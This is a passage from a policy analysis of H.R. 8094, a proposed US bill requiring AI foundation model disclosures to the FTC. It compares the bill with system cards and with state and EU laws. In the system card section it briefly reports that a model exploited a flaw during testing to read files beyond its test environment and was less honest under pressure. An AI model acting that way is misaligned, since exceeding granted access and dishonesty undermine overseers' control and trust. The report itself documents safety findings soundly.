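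Item 8 is "information on the computational power used to train and operate" a model. The bill sets no unit, so a developer might report arithmetic operations, hours of chip time or electricity. A figure in operations would let outsiders compare the model with the bill's 10^26 threshold. "Operate" could refer to the computing used for one typical answer or for the whole service. The total for the service would be more commercially sensitive, since rivals could use it to estimate how much business a company does.

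### What the public would see and what only the FTC would see

Developers would have to publish their disclosures in a "human-readable and consumer-friendly format" on their own websites, while the FTC's central website would use a machine-readable format. The machine-readable version would probably be a structured file with a fixed field for each answer. A researcher could then write a short program to find every model whose training data ended more than a year ago, or every developer that trains on users' conversations.

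No such resource exists across companies, although some companies index their own documents. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 53 cards with links, most of them with dates. Ten of the Gemini cards are dated from July to early November 2026. Readers still have to open each card to compare the models.

Some information would go only to the FTC. The bill's examples are sensitive or personally identifiable information and anything that would compromise a model's cybersecurity. The word "including" before them suggests that the FTC could add other kinds. The bill lists this confidential category among ways to make information "publicly available", which is slightly confused drafting, but the intention is clear enough.

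The bill is less clear about which category each of the eight items belongs to. Alston & Bird says companies would have to disclose all eight publicly, which fits the sponsors' complaint that the public generally cannot get such information. But subsection (b) requires only that the FTC's rules include the eight items, and a separate clause requires developers to publish "certain information". The FTC could therefore publish a summary of a model's data sources and keep its computing figures confidential. It would have trouble justifying keeping most of the list confidential, because the rules' stated purpose is to improve transparency.

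### Complying through a system card

The bill would let developers comply through a system card, but an existing card would qualify only if it contained the information the FTC had determined to be necessary. This option would mainly benefit developers by letting them add a few sections to a document they already write instead of producing a separate one.

A developer that used a system card would count as complying with "some or all" of the Act, a phrase that gives the FTC a lot of freedom. The agency could accept the card in place of the consumer-friendly page, the machine-readable file or even the confidential submission. System cards can run to hundreds of technical pages, so accepting one instead of the consumer page would give ordinary users little they don't already have. The FTC could instead accept the card as the source of the information and still require a short summary and a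 structured file.

It would also have to decide how far one document may rely on another. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for known limitations, acceptable use and safety policies. This avoids repetition, but someone reading only the newer card would miss most of what item 4 requires on limits.

Timing could be a problem too. The bill calls for transparency "before commercial deployment" without setting a number of days, and on a strict reading the day of release would be too late. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. Developers would also have to prepare these documents often. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, less than eleven weeks later.

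### An example: the system card for Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in more than 200 pages. The two models have the same weights. Fable 5.1 is open to general users and has safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. The table compares the card with the bill's eight items, based on the card's introduction, summary and table of contents headings.

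| Item | What the card gives | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data sources and collection during use | Kinds of source: public web pages, public and private datasets, artificial data from other models; the name and behaviour of the web crawler | Names of datasets or suppliers; any mention of users' data in the passage on training data |
| 2. Size and composition | Kinds of source only | Amount of data, mix of languages, demographics |
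| 3. Data governance | Removal of duplicates, filtering, respect for robots.txt, no crawling of password-protected pages | What the company's "due diligence" on data involves |
| 4. Purposes, risks, versions, incidents | Main uses, detailed findings on risk, release date, cutoff of June 2026, monitoring of internal use | A heading for past edits or for incident response |
| 5. Languages | A statement that Claude is multilingual and that quality varies by language; two multilingual tests | A list of languages alongside that statement |
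| 6. Alignment with a framework or specification | Training towards the values in Claude's constitution; a long assessment of the model's behaviour | A heading for NIST's framework, which would be optional |
| 7. Tests and precautions | Headings for health, chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, elections and child safety | Headings for the other seven fields |
| 8. Computing power | No heading | Computing used for training and operation |

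Anthropic would already satisfy most of item 4 and probably all of item 6, because its constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, is in effect a model specification. Whether it already satisfies items 1, 3 and 5 would depend on how much detail the FTC wanted. Items 2 and 8 would require mostly new material.

The card describes the model's dangers in much more detail than the bill would clearly require. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It also disclosed that the model had exploited a flaw during outside testing to read files beyond its test environment. Item 4 would require a description of "foreseen limitations or risks", but a developer could write one in a few general paragraphs.

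The card has less on the everyday decisions that the sponsors emphasise. Seven fields have no heading: national security, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, loans and housing, education, hiring, and public services. The card's standard test for social bias is relevant to several of these fields. But a bank considering Claude for screening loan applicants would find no section on credit, although the card has fourteen pages on cybersecurity.

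Having two versions of one model also complicates item 7. Anthropic ran some tests on Mythos 5.1, to measure what the model can do, and others on Fable 5.1, to measure what the public can get it to do. The card identifies the version used for each test. A short consumer page might not, and a reader could then assume that a score for the restricted version applies to the public one. The FTC would have to decide whether the two versions count as one foundation model.

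OpenAI's documents show how much a card's contents depend on the developer's choices. The GPT-6 Astra card has sections on health and on users under 18, which would count towards item 7. It has only one sentence on the sources of the training data, and that sentence mentions "diverse datasets" and filtering to reduce personal information. The seven-page European summary is dated one day before the card. OpenAI therefore had far more information ready to publish than it put in the card, and it published more because of a specific legal requirement.

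### How much detail is "sufficient"?

The bill would require a "sufficiently detailed" summary of sources but gives no standard for judging this, so the FTC could choose how much detail to require. It could settle on the level of Anthropic's sentence about public web pages, datasets and artificial data, that of OpenAI's European form, or that of a list of the thousand most-used websites with the share of data from each. It could hardly demand a list of every web page, because that would no longer be a summary.

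The right amount of detail depends on the reader. Someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot's medical advice might only need to know whether the training data included medical journals. A novelist who suspects that a developer copied her books needs titles, or at least the names of datasets. A 2023 announcement in the Falls Church News-Press presented that year's bill as a way to help people decide whether to act to protect their copyrights. The 2026 bill has no clause for that purpose, which makes it easier for the FTC to require only general categories.

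Developers would have good reason to ask for general categories, because several already face copyright lawsuits. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, told Bloomberg Government that the bill seemed aimed more at creating new avenues for litigation than at transparency. That worry is more convincing if the FTC requires the names of websites and datasets. OpenAI's list of kinds of website would be of very little use to a copyright owner in court.

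### Algorithms

The bill would let developers keep most technical details private, even though its long title includes the word "algorithms". *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that Anthropic did not disclose the models' number of parameters, architecture (the design of the network), training data or training methods. Of these, the bill would clearly require more information only about the training data. A developer could comply with all eight items without describing the network's design or how it was trained, as Beyer intends.

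The FTC might still try to require more than the eight items. Its rules would have to improve the transparency of a model's "documentation" and "operations" as well as its data and testing, and the agency could argue that a model's architecture is part of its operations. The eight items would then be a minimum, which is how Alston & Bird describes them. Developers would reply that the 2023 bill would have let the FTC add any information it judged necessary, and that the sponsors dropped this power. Developers would probably have the better argument, at least for secrets as central as architecture, because Congress would have removed the words the FTC needed.

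The eight items could also reveal a technical secret indirectly. Anyone can rearrange the usual formula for training compute to estimate a model's size:

number of parameters ≈ training compute ÷ (6 × number of training tokens)

Suppose a developer reported 25 trillion tokens under item 2 and 3 × 10^26 operations under item 8. Dividing the operations by six times the number of tokens, or 1.5 × 10^14, gives two trillion parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, this would be the number active for each token. A rival could use it to estimate what the model costs to run. The parameter estimate would be too high if the compute figure included a lot of reinforcement learning.

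Reporting in ranges would largely prevent this. OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's training data includes more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and the New York Times put the model's training compute at nearly 10^27 operations. From these figures, a competitor could infer only that the model has fewer than about 17 trillion active parameters, which is too loose a limit to be of much use. The bill would allow ranges for both figures, since it requires only a "broad description" of the data's size and "information on" computing power.

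### Redactions and trade secrets

The bill would let developers redact information to protect security, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law. These grounds would cover many technical details. For example, a developer that had tested whether its model could help make a nerve agent could publish the overall result and remove the chemical details. It could also withhold details that would help people bypass its safeguards.

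These redactions could apply to submissions to the FTC as well as to published documents. A developer might therefore remove the cybersecurity details that the bill's confidential category is meant to let the FTC see. The bill would not require the developer to give the FTC an unredacted copy to check whether the redactions were necessary.

The bill does not list trade secrets among the grounds for redaction. Suppose a developer has bought a private collection of court transcripts and expects its rivals to buy the same collection if they learn of it. Item 1 would require a summary of its data sources. The developer might try to redact the collection by arguing that losing a commercial advantage would harm the "security of the covered entity", which the bill protects. A court would probably limit that phrase to threats such as theft, sabotage and hacking, because the words around it concern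 cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

The federal-law ground would not help the developer much either, because trade secret law generally punishes people who steal or leak someone else's secret and leaves owners free to publish their own. The developer would have a better case if the seller of the transcripts had required it to keep the collection secret, since naming the collection might then expose the seller's secret. But the FTC could answer that a private contract does not cancel a duty created by Congress.

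Other parts of the bill would probably give the developer more protection. The FTC might accept "licensed legal documents" as a sufficiently detailed description of the transcripts. It could also put the collection's name in the confidential category, since "sensitive" information can reasonably include commercially sensitive information. Both outcomes would depend on how the FTC wrote the rules. A developer that disliked those rules could not redact the name by citing a right to keep trade secrets.

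The bill also does not expressly require the FTC to keep confidential submissions secret. It describes them as information "not required to be publicly displayed", which does not forbid the agency from releasing them. The FTC would enforce the rules as though the terms of the FTC Act were part of the bill, and developers would have that Act's "privileges and immunities". Any protection in the FTC Act for confidential business information would therefore probably apply. However, both provisions appear in the subsection on enforcement, so it is less certain that they would cover a routine filing by a company that had not been accused of a violation.

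Congress could settle the matter by adding trade secrets to the grounds for redaction. But developers could plausibly claim that their data suppliers, data composition and computing figures are all trade secrets, which could let them withhold most of items 1, 2 and 8 from the public. A narrower amendment could require developers to give these details to the FTC and forbid the agency from publishing them.

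## How would the FTC write and enforce the rules?

The FTC would write the rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking under section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, the ordinary way federal agencies make binding rules. Because the bill leaves so much detail to the agency, companies, authors and researchers would have their main argument over disclosure during that process.

### The ordinary procedure and section 18

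The FTC may use this ordinary procedure for consumer protection rules only where Congress has specifically allowed it, as Rebecca Kelly Slaughter explained in *Keynote Remarks*, a speech she gave as the agency's acting chair. Otherwise it must follow section 18 of the FTC Act, which lawyers often call the Magnuson-Moss procedure after the 1975 law that created it. The table compares the two procedures, using the text of section 18 in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*.

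| Stage | Ordinary procedure | Section 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the proposal | No compulsory step | An advance notice asking for suggestions, with a copy to two committees of Congress; evidence that the unfair or deceptive practice is widespread |
| Public participation | Written comments | Written comments and an informal hearing, with cross-examination where important facts are in dispute |
| Explanation of the final rule | A general statement of its basis and purpose | A statement of how common the practice is, why it is unfair or deceptive, and what the rule would do to the economy |
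| Review by a court | Mainly whether the agency acted arbitrarily or beyond its powers | Also whether substantial evidence supports the rule |

Congress added these steps because it worried about how much power it was giving the FTC. According to the American Action Forum's *Primer*, the 1975 law let the agency regulate whole industries, and a 1980 law made the process harder still, after the agency had gone further than Congress intended. The best-known dispute began in 1978, when the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children. The Washington Post's editorial board mocked the plan as the work of a "great national nanny" (Techdirt, *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, 2026). The 1980 law still bars the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for that rule.

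In 2021 the FTC made section 18 somewhat easier to use by dropping several steps it had imposed on itself, including a staff report open to public comment. But it can't drop the steps the statute requires, and it can use section 18 only against unfair or deceptive practices. A developer that doesn't publish its training compute is not obviously being unfair or deceptive, so without a law like H.R. 8094, the FTC would have trouble writing these disclosure rules at all.

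The FTC has made rules much faster by the ordinary procedure than under section 18. *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking* (Lubbers, 2015) counted the days between the proposal and publication of the FTC's rules. Seven rules that the agency completed under section 18 took 5.57 years on average, and two of them, on consumer credit and used cars, took almost nine years each. Twelve rules that it made by the ordinary procedure between 1993 and 2009, with permission from Congress, took 287 days on average, with a median of 190. Only two of these took more than a year, one on labels for alternative fuels (375 days) and one on spam email (1,105 days).

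Procedure explains only part of this gap. Lubbers also looked at ten rules that the FTC began before the 1975 law, when it could use the ordinary procedure for any consumer protection rule, and they took 2.94 years on average. A specific instruction from Congress probably saves a lot of time, because the agency then has to decide only what the rule should contain, not whether to have one. H.R. 8094 would give such an instruction, but its subject is much harder than recycled oil, for which the FTC wrote a rule in 64 days. The children's online privacy rule of 1999 is a closer precedent. It took 190 days, during which the FTC received 132 comments and held a workshop with 32 panellists.

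### The timetable

Suppose the President signed the bill on 1 March 2027. If the FTC used all the time it had, the dates would be:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2028 | The FTC issues its rules and guidance, opens a web page of resources for organisations outside the rules, and reports to Congress |
| 30 May 2028 | The rules begin to apply, 90 days after the FTC issues them |
| 1 March 2029 | The FTC completes its first review and any necessary updates |
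| Each year after that | The FTC reviews the rules again |

The one-year deadline would be tight. If the FTC took the average of 287 days to go from proposal to final rule, it would have to publish its proposal by 19 May 2027, eleven weeks after enactment. At the median of 190 days, it would have until 24 August. In that time it would have to consult three other government bodies and outside groups, and decide questions such as what "fully open-source" means. The bill provides no fallback if the FTC is late, and developers' duties would not begin until 90 days after the agency issued its rules.

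The deadline for the report to Congress looks like a drafting mistake. The FTC would have to report on the "establishment, implementation, and enforcement" of the rules by the day the rules are due, 90 days before developers would have to follow them. It could describe how it wrote the rules but would have no enforcement to report. The bill doesn't require a later report, so Congress would have to request one or rely on its ordinary oversight hearings. In this example, moving the deadline to 1 March 2030 would give the FTC nearly two years of enforcement to describe.

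The annual reviews could also take up a lot of the agency's time. The bill doesn't name a procedure for updates, but the ordinary one would presumably apply, because section 18 governs amendments only to rules that the FTC made under section 18. If each update took 287 days, updating the rules every year would occupy the FTC for more than nine months of each year. The FTC could avoid this by keeping the rules general and putting technical details, such as the names of current benchmarks, in guidance, which is quicker to change but doesn't bind developers in the same way.

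### Penalties

The bill would treat a breach of the rules as a breach of an FTC trade regulation rule, meaning one made under section 18. The FTC would get the enforcement powers that come with a section 18 rule without following that section's rulemaking procedure. It also wouldn't have to prove in each case that a missing disclosure had misled or injured someone.

This would matter most for a developer's first offence. Section 5 of the FTC Act already forbids deceptive practices, so the FTC can act today against a developer that publishes false information about a model. But it generally can't obtain a civil penalty (a non-criminal fine) until it has won an order against the practice. If a developer breaches a trade regulation rule, the FTC can seek a penalty straight away.

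The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). The figure in the statute is still $10,000, which agencies normally adjust for inflation every year. The White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment because a government shutdown had prevented publication of the October 2025 price index, which the calculation needs, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026). The maximum will probably be higher by 2028.

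Each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation. A developer that knowingly left a required summary off its website for 100 days could therefore face a penalty of up to:

100 × $53,088 = $5,308,800

The FTC might argue for a higher penalty if several models were involved, since the bill requires information on each one. By that count, five missing summaries over the same 100 days would bring the maximum to $26,544,000. A court could award much less. Under the U.S. Code, it must consider how blameworthy the company was, its previous conduct, its ability to pay and the penalty's effect on its business.

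Penalties of a few million dollars are normal for the FTC. Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* reports recent consumer protection settlements of $4 million and $15 million. A $5.3 million penalty could ruin a small developer. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than five hours, so it might fear the publicity of a case more than the penalty. If copyright lawsuits were its main worry, it might even decide that paying the penalty would cost less than the lawsuits that a detailed description of its training data could lead to.

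The FTC would also have to show that the developer knew it was breaking the rules, or that any reasonable company in its position would have known. This would be easy if the developer published nothing, but much harder if it published a short summary that the FTC thought was not "sufficiently detailed", because the developer could say it had read those words differently. The FTC could largely prevent this defence by defining the phrase precisely, or by publishing examples of good and bad summaries in its guidance. If it wrote vague rules, it would have trouble collecting penalties unless a developer published nothing or made clearly false statements.

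Besides seeking fines, the FTC could order a developer to publish the missing information. If the developer violated that order after it became final, the same maximum penalty would apply for each day, and the FTC would not have to prove that the developer acted knowingly. The agency could also sue under *15 USC 57b* for relief on behalf of people harmed by a breach of the rules. That power would probably be of little use here, because it would be hard to put a value on what someone lost by not seeing a description of training data.

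### The 14-day notice

The FTC would have to tell a company that it is a covered entity, meaning that the rules apply to it, at least fourteen days before taking any enforcement action. The agency would not have to identify the breach or give the company a chance to correct it without a penalty. FedScoop describes the requirement as notice to companies that have broken the rules, but the bill only requires notice that a company is covered.

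The notice would be most useful to companies that don't know whether they are covered, such as the small firm from the earlier example that drafts letters with an OpenAI model. It would be a formality for large developers, because the FTC could write to every well-known one on the day the rules began to apply and could act two weeks later. The letter would also help the agency prove knowledge, since the recipient could no longer claim it thought the rules didn't apply to it.

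But the requirement would leave the FTC to find covered entities. It could not penalise a little-known developer for staying silent until it had identified that developer, assessed its users, computing power or model's capabilities, and sent the notice. The bill doesn't require companies to register or tell the agency that they have crossed a threshold.

### Who could enforce the rules, and against whom

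The bill would extend the FTC's usual authority to non-profits and communications carriers. Without this change, a telephone company could offer its customers a large model with no duty to disclose, and a developer might avoid the rules by placing its models in a non-profit. The exceptions for banks, federal credit unions and airlines would remain, as would a narrower one for businesses under a 1921 law on meatpackers and stockyards.

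Only the FTC could enforce the rules. The bill doesn't let individuals sue, so a novelist who thought a data summary was too vague could complain to the agency but could not take the developer to court under the Act. The bill also gives no role to state attorneys general, although states can bring their own cases under the federal children's online privacy law. Developers would benefit from one enforcer with one interpretation of the rules. But if the FTC decided not to act, no one else could use the Act to make a developer comply.

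### Does the FTC have the capacity?

Besides writing the rules, the FTC would have to run the central website, judge whether redactions were justified, advise small businesses and check whether developers' statements were true. It would do all this without the funding that the 2023 bill offered. NIST could supply technical knowledge while the FTC wrote and updated the rules, but the bill gives NIST no role in enforcement.

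Checking for missing information would be fairly easy. An FTC employee could compare a developer's page with the list of eight items in an afternoon, and software could do the same with the machine-readable files. Checking accuracy would be much harder. To verify a developer's claim that it had removed personal information from its training data, for example, the FTC would need access to the data or to internal records, and staff who could interpret them. It could demand documents under its existing investigative powers, but the bill doesn't require developers to keep records of their training or to let anyone audit them. The agency might use its rules to require record-keeping.

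The FTC's AI cases usually haven't required investigators to check what went into a model's training data. In January 2025, for example, the agency issued an order against DoNotPay over allegedly deceptive claims about what its advertised "robot lawyer" could do, according to Covington's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). An investigator can test such a claim by reading the advertisement and trying the product, but that doesn't work for a claim about training data.

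### The FTC's recent approach to AI

The agency's current leaders have shown little interest in writing AI rules. *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (Coyer, 2026) reported that Chris Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said in January 2026 that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among its planned rules. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that could produce fake product reviews. It cited President Trump's AI Action Plan, which tells agencies to roll back decisions that hinder AI innovation. Andrew Ferguson, now the chair, had dissented from the original settlement. He argued that punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general tool stretched the agency's authority, according to *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan).

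A regulator that is reluctant to make rules without instructions from Congress may still carry out instructions it receives. Ferguson's Senate testimony in April 2026 touched on the idea of the FTC regulating AI without authorisation from Congress, according to Mondaq's *FTC Oversight Hearing*. H.R. 8094 would provide that authorisation and set a deadline. Ferguson has also been willing to criticise the industry. In September he questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported. Still, an agency that didn't want the job could meet the deadline with rules that repeated the bill's eight items and added very little.

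On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that steer their systems towards ideological goals without telling users. Such steering may be deceptive under section 5, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). The proposal responds to a December 2025 executive order that told the FTC to address state laws requiring changes to accurate AI outputs. Companies that altered outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states would risk federal enforcement, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

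Groups with different politics criticised the proposal. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth". The libertarian Cato Institute, in its *Public Comment*, shared the FTC's concern about state laws but urged the agency to show restraint in its own use of section 5.

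The bill's disclosures could both help and hurt a developer in this dispute. Suppose a developer trains its model to avoid stereotypes when it helps an employer compare job applicants. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026) explains that deception means misleading a reasonable consumer about something important, so under the FTC's theory the practice is risky mainly if the developer hides it. Publishing the model specification and the precautions for hiring decisions would therefore give the developer a good defence. But if the FTC disliked the policy, it could compare the published description with the model's actual answers and bring a case over any difference.

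### Control by the President

When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it allowed the President to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of these grounds. Their dismissal letters called their continued service "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. Slaughter sued and won in the lower court.

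The Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. Its decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* held that the limits on dismissing FTC commissioners are unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld them (Venable, *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners*, 2026). Gillian Metzger, a Columbia University law professor, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and could extend to nearly all federal employees.

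Beyer and his colleagues introduced their bill three months before this decision, when FedScoop could still describe the FTC as an independent agency. A president can now dismiss any commissioner who writes stricter rules than the White House wants, or who opens an investigation into a company it favours. A president could also use this power to press the FTC to act against a developer that had quarrelled with the administration. This is a particular concern because developers would give the FTC confidential information about their models.

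The ruling removes one of the main reasons for preferring the FTC to the Commerce Department, which would do similar work under some rival bills. It doesn't make the FTC the worse choice, because the President has always been able to dismiss the commerce secretary. Congress could reduce the ruling's effect by putting more detail into the bill itself, since a president who can dismiss commissioners still can't lawfully order them to leave out one of the eight items.

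The timetable adds to the uncertainty. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the FTC met its deadlines, commissioners answerable to President Trump would write the rules. The first annual review would be due on 1 March 2029, less than six weeks after the next president took office. A new president could replace the commissioners and have the new ones rewrite the rules within about a year, soon after developers had built their systems for complying.

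### Chilson's doubts and the sponsors' reasons

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, questioned the choice of agency soon after the bill's introduction. He now heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a group friendly to the technology industry. He told Bloomberg Government that companies might welcome a federal standard but be wary of the FTC's approach to rulemaking, especially while the agency faced criticism for being politicised.

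The sponsors have publicly focused on why transparency is needed rather than why the FTC should be in charge, but their concern for consumers is probably one reason they chose it. The FTC already polices what companies tell consumers, and it has investigators, lawyers and a system of penalties. NIST mainly writes voluntary standards and has no comparable enforcement powers. Using the FTC also means Congress would not have to create a new regulator.

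Chilson's worry about rulemaking has some basis. Because the bill uses the ordinary procedure, developers would lose the right to a hearing and to cross-examine witnesses, and a court would examine the evidence for the rules less strictly. But the section 18 procedure would probably delay the rules until most of today's models were obsolete. The FTC has also often held workshops when the law didn't require them, as Lubbers notes, and the bill would limit its rules to disclosure.

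His point about politics has become more convincing since he made it in April. The Supreme Court has since put the commissioners under the President's control, and the agency has proposed to examine the political slant of AI outputs. Consumer groups have as much reason to worry as companies do, because the commissioners could write weak rules, enforce them selectively, or both. The sponsors could partly address this concern by defining "sufficiently detailed" in the bill and letting state attorneys general enforce the rules. Developers would probably resist state enforcement, since many want a federal law partly to avoid dealing with fifty states.

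## How does the bill compare with state and European laws?

Large American AI developers already have to publish information under two California laws and the European Union's AI Act, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. H.R. 8094 overlaps most with the California and EU rules on training data. The state laws on frontier models, those trained with the most computing power, mainly concern catastrophes, which are a small part of what the bill covers.

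### California's law on training data

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system for the public in California, even if the system is free (*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, AGORA archive of AI laws, 2024). It sets no minimum for users, revenue or computing power and does not exempt open-source models. The only exemptions are for systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and for defence systems available only to federal bodies.

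AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites before each release or substantial modification. The law lists twelve points for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the collection dates, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted material. H.R. 8094 has no equivalent of the points on copyright and licensing, but it goes further than AB 2013 on what developers do with users' conversations, on the languages and demographics in the data, and on data governance.

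AB 2013 also avoids a problem in the federal bill. It covers only data "used by the developer to train" the system, so the letter-drafting firm from the earlier example would have nothing to describe, because it has never trained a model.

AB 2013 is weak on enforcement. Parker points out in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism. The state could probably still sue under its general unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A federal rule with a daily penalty would give developers a much stronger reason to comply.

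### The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has also been in force since 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that it would probably be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) traces the law's main ideas to a report by a California expert group.

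California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It mainly addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The risk of a chatbot giving thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice would not meet this definition.

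Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, listing its release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played in them.

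SB 53 also requires developers to give authorities information that the public does not see. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers must also regularly send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. H.R. 8094 would require neither incident reports nor information about models used only internally. Smaller companies with frontier models have duties under SB 53 too, but only large developers face its penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

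New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same definitions and disclosures. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, the day after Beyer introduced H.R. 8094, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

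New York also requires large developers to register by filing a statement of their ownership and contact details. They must renew it every two years and pay a share of the state's costs of running the scheme. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, and the state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. H.R. 8094 has no register and no funding. The FTC could use New York's list to find covered entities, although it would already know most of the companies on it. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

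Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, in 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must register from that date and publish a framework starting a year later. From 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. H.R. 8094 would not require an audit.

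### The EU AI Act

The EU's rules apply to providers of general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever the provider is based. As a rough guide, the European Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video. The EU AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a "systemic risk", and their providers must also test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A Claude model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would fall under these further duties but outside the three states' frontier laws.

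Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. H.R. 8094 uses the same phrase for its summary of data sources. In the EU, a European Commission template published in July 2025 sets out what the summary should contain, with sections on general information, data sources and data processing. For material copied from the web, it calls for large providers to list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gives only types of website in that field, as described earlier.

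The FTC could borrow the template, which would save it time and spare developers a second format. Developers might object that the two laws have different purposes. According to the preamble to the AI Act, the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, but the sponsors of H.R. 8094 removed the equivalent clause from their bill. A court could therefore accept a less detailed summary in the United States even though the wording is the same.

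Most of the other information the AI Act requires is not public. Providers must keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data, computing power and known or estimated energy use, and give it to regulators on request. H.R. 8094 would not clearly require the architecture or the number of parameters, even confidentially. Under the AI Act, providers must also give a separate set of documents to companies that build products on their models. Free and open-source models are exempt from both sets of documents unless they pose a systemic risk, but their providers must still publish the training summary. H.R. 8094 would exempt "fully open-source" models from all its requirements.

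These duties began on 2 August 2025, and providers of models on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. H.R. 8094 would not give the FTC power to take a model off the market.

### The laws side by side

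| Law | Whom it covers | What developers publish | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8094 (proposed) | Providers of foundation models with risky capabilities, more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, or more than 10^26 training operations | Data sources and size, purposes, limits, test results and computing power, except what the FTC keeps confidential | 90 days after the FTC issues rules | $53,088 per violation, with each day of a continuing failure counted separately |
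| California AB 2013 | Anyone who makes or substantially modifies a public generative AI system | Summary of datasets | 1 January 2026 | None in the law itself |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; report on each new model | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
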